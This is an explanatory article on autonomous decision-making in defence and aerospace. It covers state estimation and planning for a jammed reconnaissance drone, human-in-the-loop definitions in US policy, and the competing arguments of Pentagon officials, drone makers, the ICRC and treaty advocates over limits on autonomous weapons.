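# Autonomous decision-making in defence and aerospace systems

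## How a machine decides from a model of its surroundings

Autonomous decision-making in defence and aerospace is the choice of actions by software rather than by a pilot or an operator. The software may pull a fighter out of a dive, aim an interceptor at an incoming missile, fly a drone to a map reference or rank targets for a headquarters. Much of this software is physical-world AI, or physical AI, which senses its physical surroundings and acts in them. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) includes robots and self-driving cars in the same category. Governments, engineers and campaigners disagree about how much of this decision-making people should hand over, especially where the action can kill. Following their argument requires knowing what information the software has and how it uses that information to choose an action.

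A machine decides using an environment model, meaning any representation of its surroundings that it uses to judge what is there and what will happen next. An aircraft near the ground needs to judge both. The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) makes the same division, between representing the world and forecasting it. Researchers differ in how much weight they give each part. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), for instance, puts understanding the present first and treats prediction mainly as a way to test and use that understanding.

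Suppose a small reconnaissance drone is flying toward a ridge at night. A jammer cut off its satellite navigation several minutes ago, its camera cannot see the slope, and its software must decide whether to climb. Climbing would drain the battery and expose the drone to enemy radar. Staying low is safe if the ridge is still far away.

### From sensor readings to a state estimate

Without satellites, the drone falls back on inertial navigation. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure its motion, and software adds up these measurements to estimate its position, so the errors accumulate too. Park and Bang (2025) model this drift in *Contours-seeking Proposal Density Particle Filter and Resilient Terrain-referenced Navigation*. A constant velocity error produces a position error that grows in proportion to time, while a constant acceleration error produces one that grows with the square of time.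 A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared therefore puts the estimated position off by 450 metres after five minutes.

*Terrain-Aided Navigation Without Raycasting* (2025) traces one remedy to a 1950s system called TERCOM, short for terrain contour matching. A radar altimeter measures the drone's height above the ground, and a barometric altimeter measures its height above sea level. The difference is the elevation of the ground below, which the software looks up on a stored map.

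Many places share an elevation, so one reading seldom identifies a single spot, and the software has to keep track of several possible locations at once. It does this with a state estimate, which is its current best guess about the drone and its surroundings, along with how uncertain that guess is. The state is whatever matters for the decision, here position, height and speed. The estimate assigns a probability to each possible state, and engineers use "belief" as a technical term for that set of probabilities.

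Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the two steps that keep a belief current. The first is prediction. The software takes the old belief b, the action a that the drone has just carried out, and the probability that this action moves it from state s to state s′, and works out where the drone should be by now:

predicted b(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × b(s), summed over all states s

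The second step is the Bayesian update, which brings in the new observation o:

new b(s) ∝ p(o | s) × predicted b(s)

For each possible state of the drone, the new belief is proportional to the likelihood of the observation times the predicted belief. The likelihood is the probability of getting this reading if the drone were in that state. "Proportional" means that the software then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

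Suppose inertial navigation puts the drone about 1,500 metres short of the crest, but 1,000 and 2,000 metres are also possible. The altimeters give a ground elevation of 340 metres. The map shows that elevation at 1,000 metres from the crest, where the slope begins, and at 2,000 metres, where there is a small hill. The ground between them is lower. Assume that a reading has a likelihood of 0.8 if it fits the map and 0.1 if it does not.

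| Distance to the crest | Predicted belief | Likelihood of the reading | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 1,500 m | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 m | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The reading almost rules out the position that previously looked most likely and leaves the other two tied. A second reading 250 metres further on can break the tie. If the ground has risen to 380 metres, which fits only the nearest of the three candidates, the same calculation gives that candidate a probability of 86 per cent, against 3 and 11 per cent for the others. This ignores the small drift the drone has accumulated between readings.

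The likelihood contains everything the designers know about their sensors, and what they leave out can cause errors in the drone's position estimate. Typical radar altimeters use wavelengths of a few centimetres, which rarely penetrate foliage, so over a forest they measure the distance to the treetops. Park and Bang therefore model the altimeter's error with two peaks, one around zero and one around the average height of the local trees, which is 7.5 metres in their illustration. Software that assumed a single peak would mistake the treetops for higher ground and misjudge the drone's position.

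A tie like the one in the table also shows why a single "best guess" can be dangerous. The average of the three positions, weighted by the new belief, is 1,500 metres, where the drone probably is not. Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) met this problem on a real aircraft in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*. They built a drone for a German competition with a 9-kilometre course, flown below 25 metres and without satellite navigation. Its laser scanner measured the heights of trees and buildings, and the software matched them against a height map made beforehand. The software represented its belief with a particle filter, which keeps a set of guessed positions, copies those that fit the latest reading and discards the rest. The guesses often split into separate clusters, so the team used the centre of the largest cluster instead of averaging all the guesses,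 as most earlier systems did.

This correction reduced the typical position error from 53 metres to 7 on a 1,256-metre flight through forest. On two other competition flights, the corrected position was one and two metres less accurate than the uncorrected one. Those differences mean little, because the team had to reconstruct the true flight path from camera and laser recordings and could place its landmarks only to within about five metres. The longest flight listed covered 1.4 of the 9 kilometres before the battery ran low.

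### From the estimate to an action

A belief alone does not move the drone. The software also needs a policy, the rule that turns a state estimate into an action. Engineers may write the rule or a network may learn it, and in both cases the usual way to say what a *good* rule would be is a Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- a set of states s, such as the drone's possible positions and heights;
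- a set of actions a, such as "climb" and "hold height";
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, which leave room for gusts and sluggish motors;
- costs c(s, a), a number for how bad it is to take action a in state s.

The name refers to the mathematician Andrey Markov and to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the drone's earlier history. Many authors, including Oh, maximise rewards, while others minimise costs. The two are equivalent because a cost is a reward with a minus sign.

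The rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, counting later costs as well as the immediate one. With k steps still to go, the lowest total that the drone can expect from state s is

Vₖ(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′) ], summed over all next states s′, with V₀ = 0

For each possible action, the machine adds the immediate cost to the average of the lowest total costs achievable from the states that may follow. It then picks the action with the smallest sum. This splits one long decision into many short ones, which a computer can solve by working backwards from the last step.

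The method so far assumes the state is known, but the drone has only a belief about its state. Its software must therefore average over that belief too, which makes the process "partially observable". In this example, climbing carries a penalty of 5 wherever the drone is. Holding height carries a penalty of 100 if the crest is 1,000 metres away, because the drone would then have too little room left to climb, and 0 if the crest is farther off. The expected penalty for holding height is 0.25 × 100 = 25 before the first altimeter reading and 44 after it. Both are higher than the penalty of 5 for climbing, so the drone should climb, even though its most likely position before the reading was safe.

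With these penalties, the drone climbs whenever the chance of being at the nearest position is above 5 per cent. That threshold follows from the penalties of 5 and 100, which a person chose, and much of what looks like a machine's judgement comes from choices like these. A designer who cared more about radar exposure would have built a drone that flies closer to hillsides.

In one well-known case, software can act as if its average estimate were the truth without any loss in performance. According to Zhu, this holds when the motion and sensor readings follow linear equations, the penalty grows with the square of the deviation, and the errors follow a bell curve. Many autopilots come close enough to these conditions in level flight, but a drone matching hills to a map does not, because the height of the ground does not vary linearly with position.

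Werner and colleagues describe a typical chain of steps for turning a decision into action. Laser scans update a 60-metre-square map of the nearest obstacles ten times a second. A search algorithm finds a path through the gaps, a second program bends the path into one that the airframe can fly, and a controller turns it into motor commands. Systems of this sort commonly plan many steps ahead, carry out only the first and then plan again from fresh readings, a method called model predictive control. The drone at the ridge does the same. It starts to climb and takes its second reading on the way up. The probability is now 86 per cent, which gives it reason to keep climbing.

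### Where the environment model comes from

So far, engineers have written every part of the drone's model: the elevation map, the equations of motion, the altimeter's error curve and the table of costs. This is the oldest way to build an environment model, and it is still common in aviation. Engineers can check each number in such a model, but it lacks anything nobody thought to write down, such as a radio mast built after the survey.

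In a second approach, engineers write a simulator in which a neural network learns a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The network repeatedly flies simulated drones towards simulated ridges, and a program scores each flight. After each round, the training process adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to favour behaviour that scored well. A simulator suits this method, called reinforcement learning, because crashes do no damage and thousands of flights can run side by side. The network may well learn how a slope steepens or how wind spills over a crest, but it produces no separate forecast that anyone could read. It also learns the simulator's mistakes. The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when behaviour learned in a simulator is used in the real world. Zhu attributes it to mismatches between the simulator and reality and to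 situations that the training did not cover.

The third way is to let a network learn the model itself from data. The network trains on recordings of what sensors registered and what the aircraft did, and learns to predict what came next, either as full images or as a compressed description of the scene. The result is called a learned world model. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, compares it with a video game. Programmers write a game's gravity, collisions and lighting in millions of lines of code, whereas a learned model encodes them in its weights as a by-product of training. Oh describes how a machine uses such a model as an internal simulator. The drone's software would feed in the last seconds of sensor data together with "climb", then with "hold height", and compare the two predicted futures before choosing either action. The same model can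 also serve a new task, because its knowledge of how the world moves still applies when the objective changes.

As Zhu points out, "world model" can mean a predictor, a video generator or a simulator, and some researchers would say that even a bare policy contains one implicitly. Real aircraft also mix the approaches, so it makes more sense to ask where a given component's model came from than to sort whole aircraft into types. The competition drone, for example, flew on a hand-written map and planner but recognised the flags marking its course with a neural network, which the team trained first on images from a simulated copy of the airfield and then on real recordings.

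### Who has the last word

The usual terms distinguish three degrees of human involvement in the loop from sensors to action. With a person *in* the loop, someone must approve each action, so the drone proposes to climb and waits. With a person *on* the loop, the drone climbs unless someone vetoes it. With a person *out of* the loop, nobody is involved once the system is running. Someone who jams a drone's satellite signal may well jam its radio link too. A drone that has to wait for approval then gets none and does not climb. One that climbs unless vetoed still gets over the ridge, but no veto can reach it, so in practice its supervisor is out of the loop.

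The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines one as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Selecting means identifying the particular target or group of targets to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, but it may by itself find and track possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank those already selected, time the shot and home in on the target. For example, a missile that steers itself into an aircraft the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous.

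A weapon that hunts down tanks may be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the operator selects the targets. If the operator selects a "specific target group", such as one particular column of enemy tanks, the weapon remains semi-autonomous. If the order is to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon counts as autonomous, because the operator has named only a type and the weapon finds its own targets.

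The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that this definition rests mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Even a crude device meets it if the device picks its own targets. The briefing matches the directive's categories to the three degrees: semi-autonomous is in the loop, operator-supervised is on the loop, and fully autonomous is out of the loop. It treats supervised weapons as separate from autonomous ones, but the directive's glossary counts them as a kind of autonomous weapon because they can attack without further input, even though an operator can stop them. People who cite US policy can therefore disagree about whether a missile defence battery with a veto button is an autonomous weapon. Under the glossary, it is one if it picks its own targets.

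Other governments have not adopted the American wording, and there is no agreed international definition. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no common understanding of the term even within the US debate. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would extend the term to the software that links sensors to weapons. The American wording may also change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December.

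The definition covers the use of force but not flying, and the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. The reconnaissance drone could cross the ridge, photograph a valley and come home without any human command, and it would not be a weapon system under this policy. Adding a missile would not change its navigation software or its freedom to climb, turn and dodge. If the missile could go only to a target that an operator had picked, the aircraft would be autonomous in flying and semi-autonomous in using force.

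Both kinds of decision can use the same mathematics of states, probabilities and costs, but they need different information. The decision about the ridge depends on physical facts, and a map and two altimeters can supply many of them. For a strike, the state has to include whether the person beside the truck is a soldier, and the costs have to include a number for being wrong about it. Conversely, an aircraft with no autonomy in flight can carry an autonomous weapon. A pilot on the ground may fly the aircraft by hand throughout and release a munition that searches an area and chooses what to hit.

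## The case for letting machines act with little supervision

Some US defence officials, drone makers and analysts want people to approve far fewer of a machine's actions one by one. Hardly any of them want no supervision at all, but they all see delay as harmful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would match the degree of autonomy to the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. *Defining Autonomy*, which Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande wrote for CSIS, argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and proposes eventually moving people from in the loop, where they approve each action, to on the loop, where they have only a veto.

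### Jammed links and scarce crews

Bondar and Mande call the radio link between a drone and its operator a "tether". Most of today's drones need it to fly, navigate, identify a target and fire. When a jammer, a hill or the curvature of the Earth cuts the link, these drones crash or drift off course. An enemy will always attack the link, so a drone that has to wait for a person is least useful in the heaviest fighting. Bondar and Mande therefore want drones that take a goal from a person and work out the rest, including how to find and strike the target.

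Jamming alone does not fully justify that conclusion. A drone that steers itself to a target picked by an operator before the link failed is still semi-autonomous under the US directive. Jamming is a reason to let the machine choose its own targets only when nobody can pick them beforehand, for example when it hunts trucks that keep moving. A commander could also order drones to break off when they lose contact, and accept that some strikes will fail. Some drones in Ukraine trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the fibre's length limits their range.

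One argument for autonomy is that it would reduce the number of people needed for military operations. A typical strike in Ukraine needs a pilot for each drone, an operator to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander to decide on the attack. Bondar and Mande estimate that one first-person-view drone, a small craft that its pilot steers by video, needs three to six people. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Crews can also be lost, and rescuing them can take a large force. After the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran on 2 April 2026, the operation to bring back its crew of two involved 155 aircraft. Bondar and Mande conclude that "software is the only way out" of this dependence on people.

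Most of the jobs involved in operating an armed drone do not include deciding whom to attack. Software that flies the drone and watches the feeds can replace the pilot and the sensor operator, but someone still has to load the explosive. Removing the commander as well saves one more person. When a single commander oversees a hundred drones, however, the shortage may be of time rather than people, because requests for approval can arrive faster than anyone can consider them.

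### Seconds to decide

Michael's favourite example is Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. He told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026 that an interceptor based in space might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it separates into decoys and several munitions. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes the exchange. Nobody can practically station people in orbit to see, aim and fire in that time, he argued in an interview with Pirate Wires. For such a case to justify taking people out of the decision, four things have to be true:

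- the time available is shorter than a person needs;
- doing nothing in that time is likely to cost lives;
- the machine can tell a real target from everything else;
- a mistaken shot does little harm.

One argument for letting machines act with little supervision is that people may have too little time to decide. A missile at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level, so a ship that first detects it 30 kilometres away has about 18 seconds to respond. A propeller drone detected 5 kilometres away and flying at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to arrive, which is enough for a person to look at a screen and decide. If twenty drones arrive together, that person has five seconds for each. Navies accepted this reasoning decades ago. The Phalanx gun, in service on US warships since 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself.

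Michael says that a shot in space carries little risk of harm because it happens far from people and targets only a weapon that is already attacking, SecurityWeek reports. He also asks who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

Even a company that fell out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons seems to have accepted much of this. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had barred customers from using it in fully autonomous weapons. By Michael's account, the company offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for drone swarms. He refused, saying that he could not predict every use for the next 20 years, and demanded permission for "all lawful use". Anthropic replied that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The two sides remember the talks differently. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened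 after tense exchange over missile attacks*, published by Semafor, cites people familiar with the administration as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the Pentagon should check with the company during an attack.

The argument that machines must act because humans are too slow applies only when a decision has to be made within seconds. It supports a list of exceptions to close human supervision better than a general permission for machines to act with little of it, though Michael has a point that a list drawn up in advance will miss something.

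Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, also bases his case on speed, but he mostly means how fast the military adopts AI. In a January 2026 memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he told commanders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. He has also said that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks, according to an official account published by Air University. The 90-second window does not support his case, because a weapon that has to fire within seconds can still spend years in testing.

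### Whether two automated forces could start a war

The main objection to the speed argument comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the original 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive. In *Army of None* (2018), he warns of a "flash war", modelled on the stock market's "flash crash", in which two automated forces react to each other and escalate before anyone can intervene.

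On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, explained how this happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A fund had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and began trading them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Each program followed its own rule, and the fall came from the way the rules interacted. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading for five seconds.

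Armies would have a harder time. They keep their software secret, so neither side can test how its own will interact with the enemy's. No authority above them can halt the fighting as an exchange can halt trading, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards, as the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of that day. Rules that lawyers might approve separately could still combine to escalate a conflict. Suppose one side's software mistakes a radar signal for an attack and fires. The other side's software correctly detects the shot and strikes the launcher, and the first side's software fires back.

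Supporters can reply that this loop needs a rule that automatically answers an attack with a strike on the attacker. Michael's base-defence laser has no such rule; it shoots at drones and stops when no more arrive. Two forces that automated only defences of this kind could not drive each other to escalate, because neither defence sends anything for the other to shoot at. People would still decide whether to strike back. Designers can also add limits similar to the five-second halt, such as a maximum number of shots or a time after which the weapon needs a fresh order. A defence that works may even slow a crisis, because leaders who don't expect to lose their forces within minutes have less reason to fire first.

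This reply is persuasive for the laser but much less so for the interceptor in space. To hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch, the interceptor would have to fire while the missile was still climbing from Chinese territory and its destination might be uncertain. If the rocket turned out to be carrying a satellite, an American weapon would have attacked China unprovoked. Michael's "low risk" is plausible for bystanders, but it leaves out how the other government would react. The reply also does not cover the swarms of armed attack drones that the Pentagon wants.

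There is little evidence on whether the speed of autonomous systems leads to unintended escalation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, reports that it did in a wargame with autonomous systems on both sides. One game shows that this can happen among players, but not how likely it would be in a real crisis.

### Machines that do not panic or take revenge

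Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argues that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he starts from how badly people behave in war, citing a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Frightened soldiers shoot early because waiting could get them killed, and angry ones may want revenge for a dead friend. A machine has neither motive, and because only equipment is lost if it is destroyed, its designers can make it hold fire when the target is uncertain.

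Arkin also points to errors people make under stress, when they fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing. To prevent unlawful attacks, Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each of the weapon's planned attacks against coded rules of war and blocks it unless the rules permit it.

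All of this depends on the machine recognising civilians. If it mistakes them for combatants, its governor will approve an unlawful attack. Arkin accepts this, and he has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can do at least as well as soldiers. His argument therefore supports doing the research, and using the weapons only if the research succeeds. A machine's lack of emotion also does not protect anyone from a commander who wants revenge, and using a machine may remove a soldier who would have refused the order.

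Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the drone maker Anduril, makes the case more bluntly. He says in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* that anyone who kills people has to minimise collateral damage, so there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology". His usual example is a land mine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. The example shows that adding sensors to an indiscriminate weapon can save lives, but it is little evidence for replacing a soldier who can already see the bus.

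Drone makers have not settled on how much autonomy weapons should have. In 2022 Luckey said that Anduril would always keep a "human in the loop" (UTS, 2022). Two years later Brandon Tseng, co-founder of the rival firm Shield AI, said of fully autonomous weapons that "no one wants that". Days afterwards, Luckey gave the land-mine example in a talk. A TechCrunch article excerpted on Slashdot described his remarks as showing openness to such weapons, or at least scepticism about the arguments against them.

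### The commander answers for the weapon

At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, US diplomats argue that the law already places responsibility on people. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani set out their reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The laws of war require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, and take precautions. Commanders also set the limits of the mission, and lawyers review the weapon before anyone uses it. Someone is therefore responsible for every attack, whether or not a person approved the shot. On this view, a fixed rule about human control adds nothing to accountability and may slow a force down against enemies who ignore it.

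US officials think the appropriate amount of human judgement varies with the weapon. A defence against drones may need less human input during the fight than a munition that circles over a city looking for a target. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

The argument is weakest when a commander cannot predict what a weapon will select. An artillery officer knows roughly where a shell will land and can fairly answer for it, but this commander may be legally liable for a mistake they had no real chance to prevent. Mako and Al-Thani fear that responsibility could become a formality, and they cite reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by the Lavender software. Those operators were in the loop, so the case counts against both the American assurance that human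 judgement will remain in place and the idea that requiring a person's approval is enough to secure it.

### From Replicator to Autonomous Warfare Command

The US government has backed buying and organising drones on a large scale. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched Replicator, a programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones within two years, mainly for the Pacific. An opinion piece in Defense One (2026) attributes its disappointing results to technical faults and to drones that fitted poorly into existing command systems. In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The group started with 225 million dollars, and the White House requested 54.6 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, about 240 times as much.

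In April 2026 Hegseth told Congress to expect a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, placed under one of the military's top-level headquarters. By 30 September the plan had become a top-level headquarters itself, Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. Its purpose is to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across all the services, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Hegseth called it "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". The United States was then seven months into a war with Iran, and the Army had recently ordered a specialist drone unit in Europe to become ordinary infantry again, according to the Associated Press's *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026).

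A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set the command up. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, made public two days later. It sets these deadlines:

- 4 December 2026 for guidance to the forces and for directions to the services on careers in robotics;
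- 31 December 2026 for talks with Congress about the command's powers;
- 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander;
- 1 October 2027 for an initial operational capability.

A new command of this rank needs legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass any, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. Money may be the harder problem. In *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, Myers (2026) reported in October that the start-up funds depended on a budget bill that might not pass.

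The mission in the memo is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems with industry and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does. This mission doesn't change who approves a strike, since unmanned systems include drones that a person steers by remote control. The 2023 directive's rules on human judgment still apply, at least until the Pentagon publishes the update that the June presidential memorandum ordered.

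## The case for binding legal limits on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds only the US armed forces, and a president can order changes to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would bind every country that joins it. So do Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and about a hundred governments. Shortly before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act there would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

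The ICRC wants to ban the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the rest. "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons", the ICRC (2026) wrote in an August briefing.

### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) gives the fullest account of the proposal. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers even landmines, is close to the American one but adds that sensor readings that match a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, trigger a strike.

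The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon outright:

- those whose workings and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain;
- those that soldiers use, or engineers design, to attack people directly.

Any other autonomous weapon would have to stay within these limits:

- it may attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships;
- it may operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and for a limited number of strikes;
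- it may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian property;
- a person must be able to supervise it and switch it off in time, or, where that is not feasible, it must destroy or disable itself.

The table applies these rules to some weapons and software, including several from the debate about speed and jamming.

| System | Under the ICRC's rules |
|---|---|
| A warship's gun that fires by itself at missiles on the open sea | Lawful, if someone can stop it |
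| A munition that searches empty desert for tanks for 20 minutes | Lawful, if its behaviour is predictable |
| The same munition over a town | Unlawful, because civilians are present |
| A drone that searches for soldiers | Unlawful everywhere |
| A drone that homes in on a truck its operator picked before the link failed | Not covered, because a person chose the target |
| Software such as Lavender that proposes people to attack | Not covered, because a person makes the decision |

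The treaty would therefore still allow armies to use one of the main remedies for jamming. It also would not restrict the Lavender targeting software, despite reports that its targets were approved hurriedly. The ICRC treats such software as a separate problem.

Read literally, the rule about civilians would forbid a missile defence system from firing by itself over a city, even to protect the people living there. Negotiators would probably have to write an exception.

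### Judging a strike before anyone knows the target

The principle of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives, but not on civilians or their property. A person's status can change within seconds. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or lies wounded and defenceless, and a civilian is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Applying these rules can depend on a person's intentions, which no sensor can measure. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base loses legal protection if he is taking them to help the other side, but not if he wants them for personal gain.

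Surrender is hard to recognise too. Some states regard a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it may look much the same on camera. In the terms used for the drone at the ridge, the observation is about equally likely in both cases, so a Bayesian update hardly changes the belief about whether the soldier is surrendering.

People also make these mistakes, and Arkin's point that a machine does not have to act at once applies here. Better sensors may one day make machines more accurate than people. The ICRC also makes an argument that does not depend on error rates. The law requires the people who plan or carry out an attack to judge it, and someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement before knowing what it will hit. In the ICRC's view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because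 no person assesses anything after that. The commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it shuts down, would be lawful.

The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. But if an attack begins only when the sensors find a match, no person has judged that attack.

The judgement is easier for some objects than for others. A tank is military by nature, and its status does not change from one hour to the next. A hotel is a military objective only while it serves a military purpose, such as housing troops, as is a civilian truck borrowed by an army. A weapon that responds to the sound of one type of submarine is unlikely to sink a merchant ship, but one that targets soldiers' utility trucks may hit a truck of the same model carrying fleeing families.

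Even if a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software could estimate how many people are near a target, but the law contains no formula for "excessive", and both the expected harm and the military advantage can change after launch. Buses may queue beside a roadside radar that had nobody near it earlier, and destroying the radar may matter much less once an air raid is over. A commander who sends out a munition for six hours therefore has to make a single judgement about proportionality that holds for the whole period.

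Governments also disagree about whether to weigh each strike separately. The ICRC accepts that several strikes on the radars of one air-defence network can be weighed together because they serve a single aim, but unrelated strikes by the same weapon cannot.

A third rule requires commanders to take all feasible precautions, including calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. This limits the argument from speed, because a commander cannot plead that a weapon was too fast to stop if a slower one would have worked. Michael's space interceptor passes this test because, by his account, no slower weapon could do what it does.

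### Weapons that their users cannot predict

The law already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that an opaque autonomous weapon belongs in this category because its users cannot tell what will set it off, so launching it amounts to "blind firing".

The clearest case for binding limits is a weapon that keeps learning after launch, and so may no longer behave as it did when lawyers reviewed it. Another is a swarm, whose members can together behave in ways that nobody designed into any one of them. The ICRC says that a commander could know such a swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities, and doubts that this is enough.

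Reliance on probabilities is not enough by itself to justify limits on autonomous weapons. Artillery officers also work with probabilities, since shells scatter around the point of aim, but that scatter stays much the same whatever the enemy does. The better argument for limits is that a neural network's error rate holds only for conditions like those of its tests, and an enemy who paints, covers or imitates vehicles is trying to create different conditions.

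Most of the dispute is likely to be about networks that engineers train and then freeze, so that they do not change after launch. A long test record may allow good predictions of how such a network will behave, but often nobody can explain why it made a particular choice. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand, predict *and* explain what a weapon does, and it lists weapons with machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. Applied strictly, that standard could ban a large share of modern target recognition, though the ban would be much narrower if a good test record were enough.

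### Whether a machine should kill people at all

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if they never hit a civilian. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality. On this view, killing someone because a sensor reading matched a profile, without any person considering whether to kill them, is an affront to human dignity. When the ICRC presented its proposal, its then president, Peter Maurer, based the ban on using autonomous weapons to target people partly on such ethical concerns.

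One can reply that a shell cannot consider its victims either, and that a dead soldier is no better off because an operator thought before firing. Supporters of a ban would say that the gunner at least decided to fire at those people, in that place, at that time. This argument is stronger for a gunner who can see the people he is firing at than for one who shells a map square based on a day-old report.

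The dignity argument also covers more weapons than the ICRC's ban. A weapon that targets a tank kills the crew with no more reflection than one that targets a soldier on foot. The ICRC's proposal allows the strike on the tank, so dignity alone cannot explain where it draws the line. The difficulty of recognising when someone is surrendering or wounded explains it better.

Still, evidence about accuracy cannot settle this question. In his remark about "inferior technology", Luckey assumes that what matters is who dies, while Heyns was also concerned with how the decision to kill is made.

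### What meaningful human control would require

Supporters of a treaty call their standard "meaningful human control", but the term has no agreed definition and governments use several competing phrases. The ICRC's limits spell out what the standard would require in practice. A person would not have to approve every shot, but an officer launching a munition would have to know what can trigger it, which other objects in the area might do so, how long it will search and how to stop it.

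Limits on area and time can prevent more wrongful strikes than better software can. Suppose that one civilian vehicle resembling the target appears per hour in every 100 square kilometres, and that the software mistakes 5 per cent of such vehicles for the target. A drone with several missiles that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours will meet 24 of these vehicles on average and attack 1.2 of them. If the same drone searches 10 square kilometres for half an hour, it will attack one about once every 400 flights. The tighter limits cut the expected number of wrongful strikes by a factor of 480, with no change to the software.

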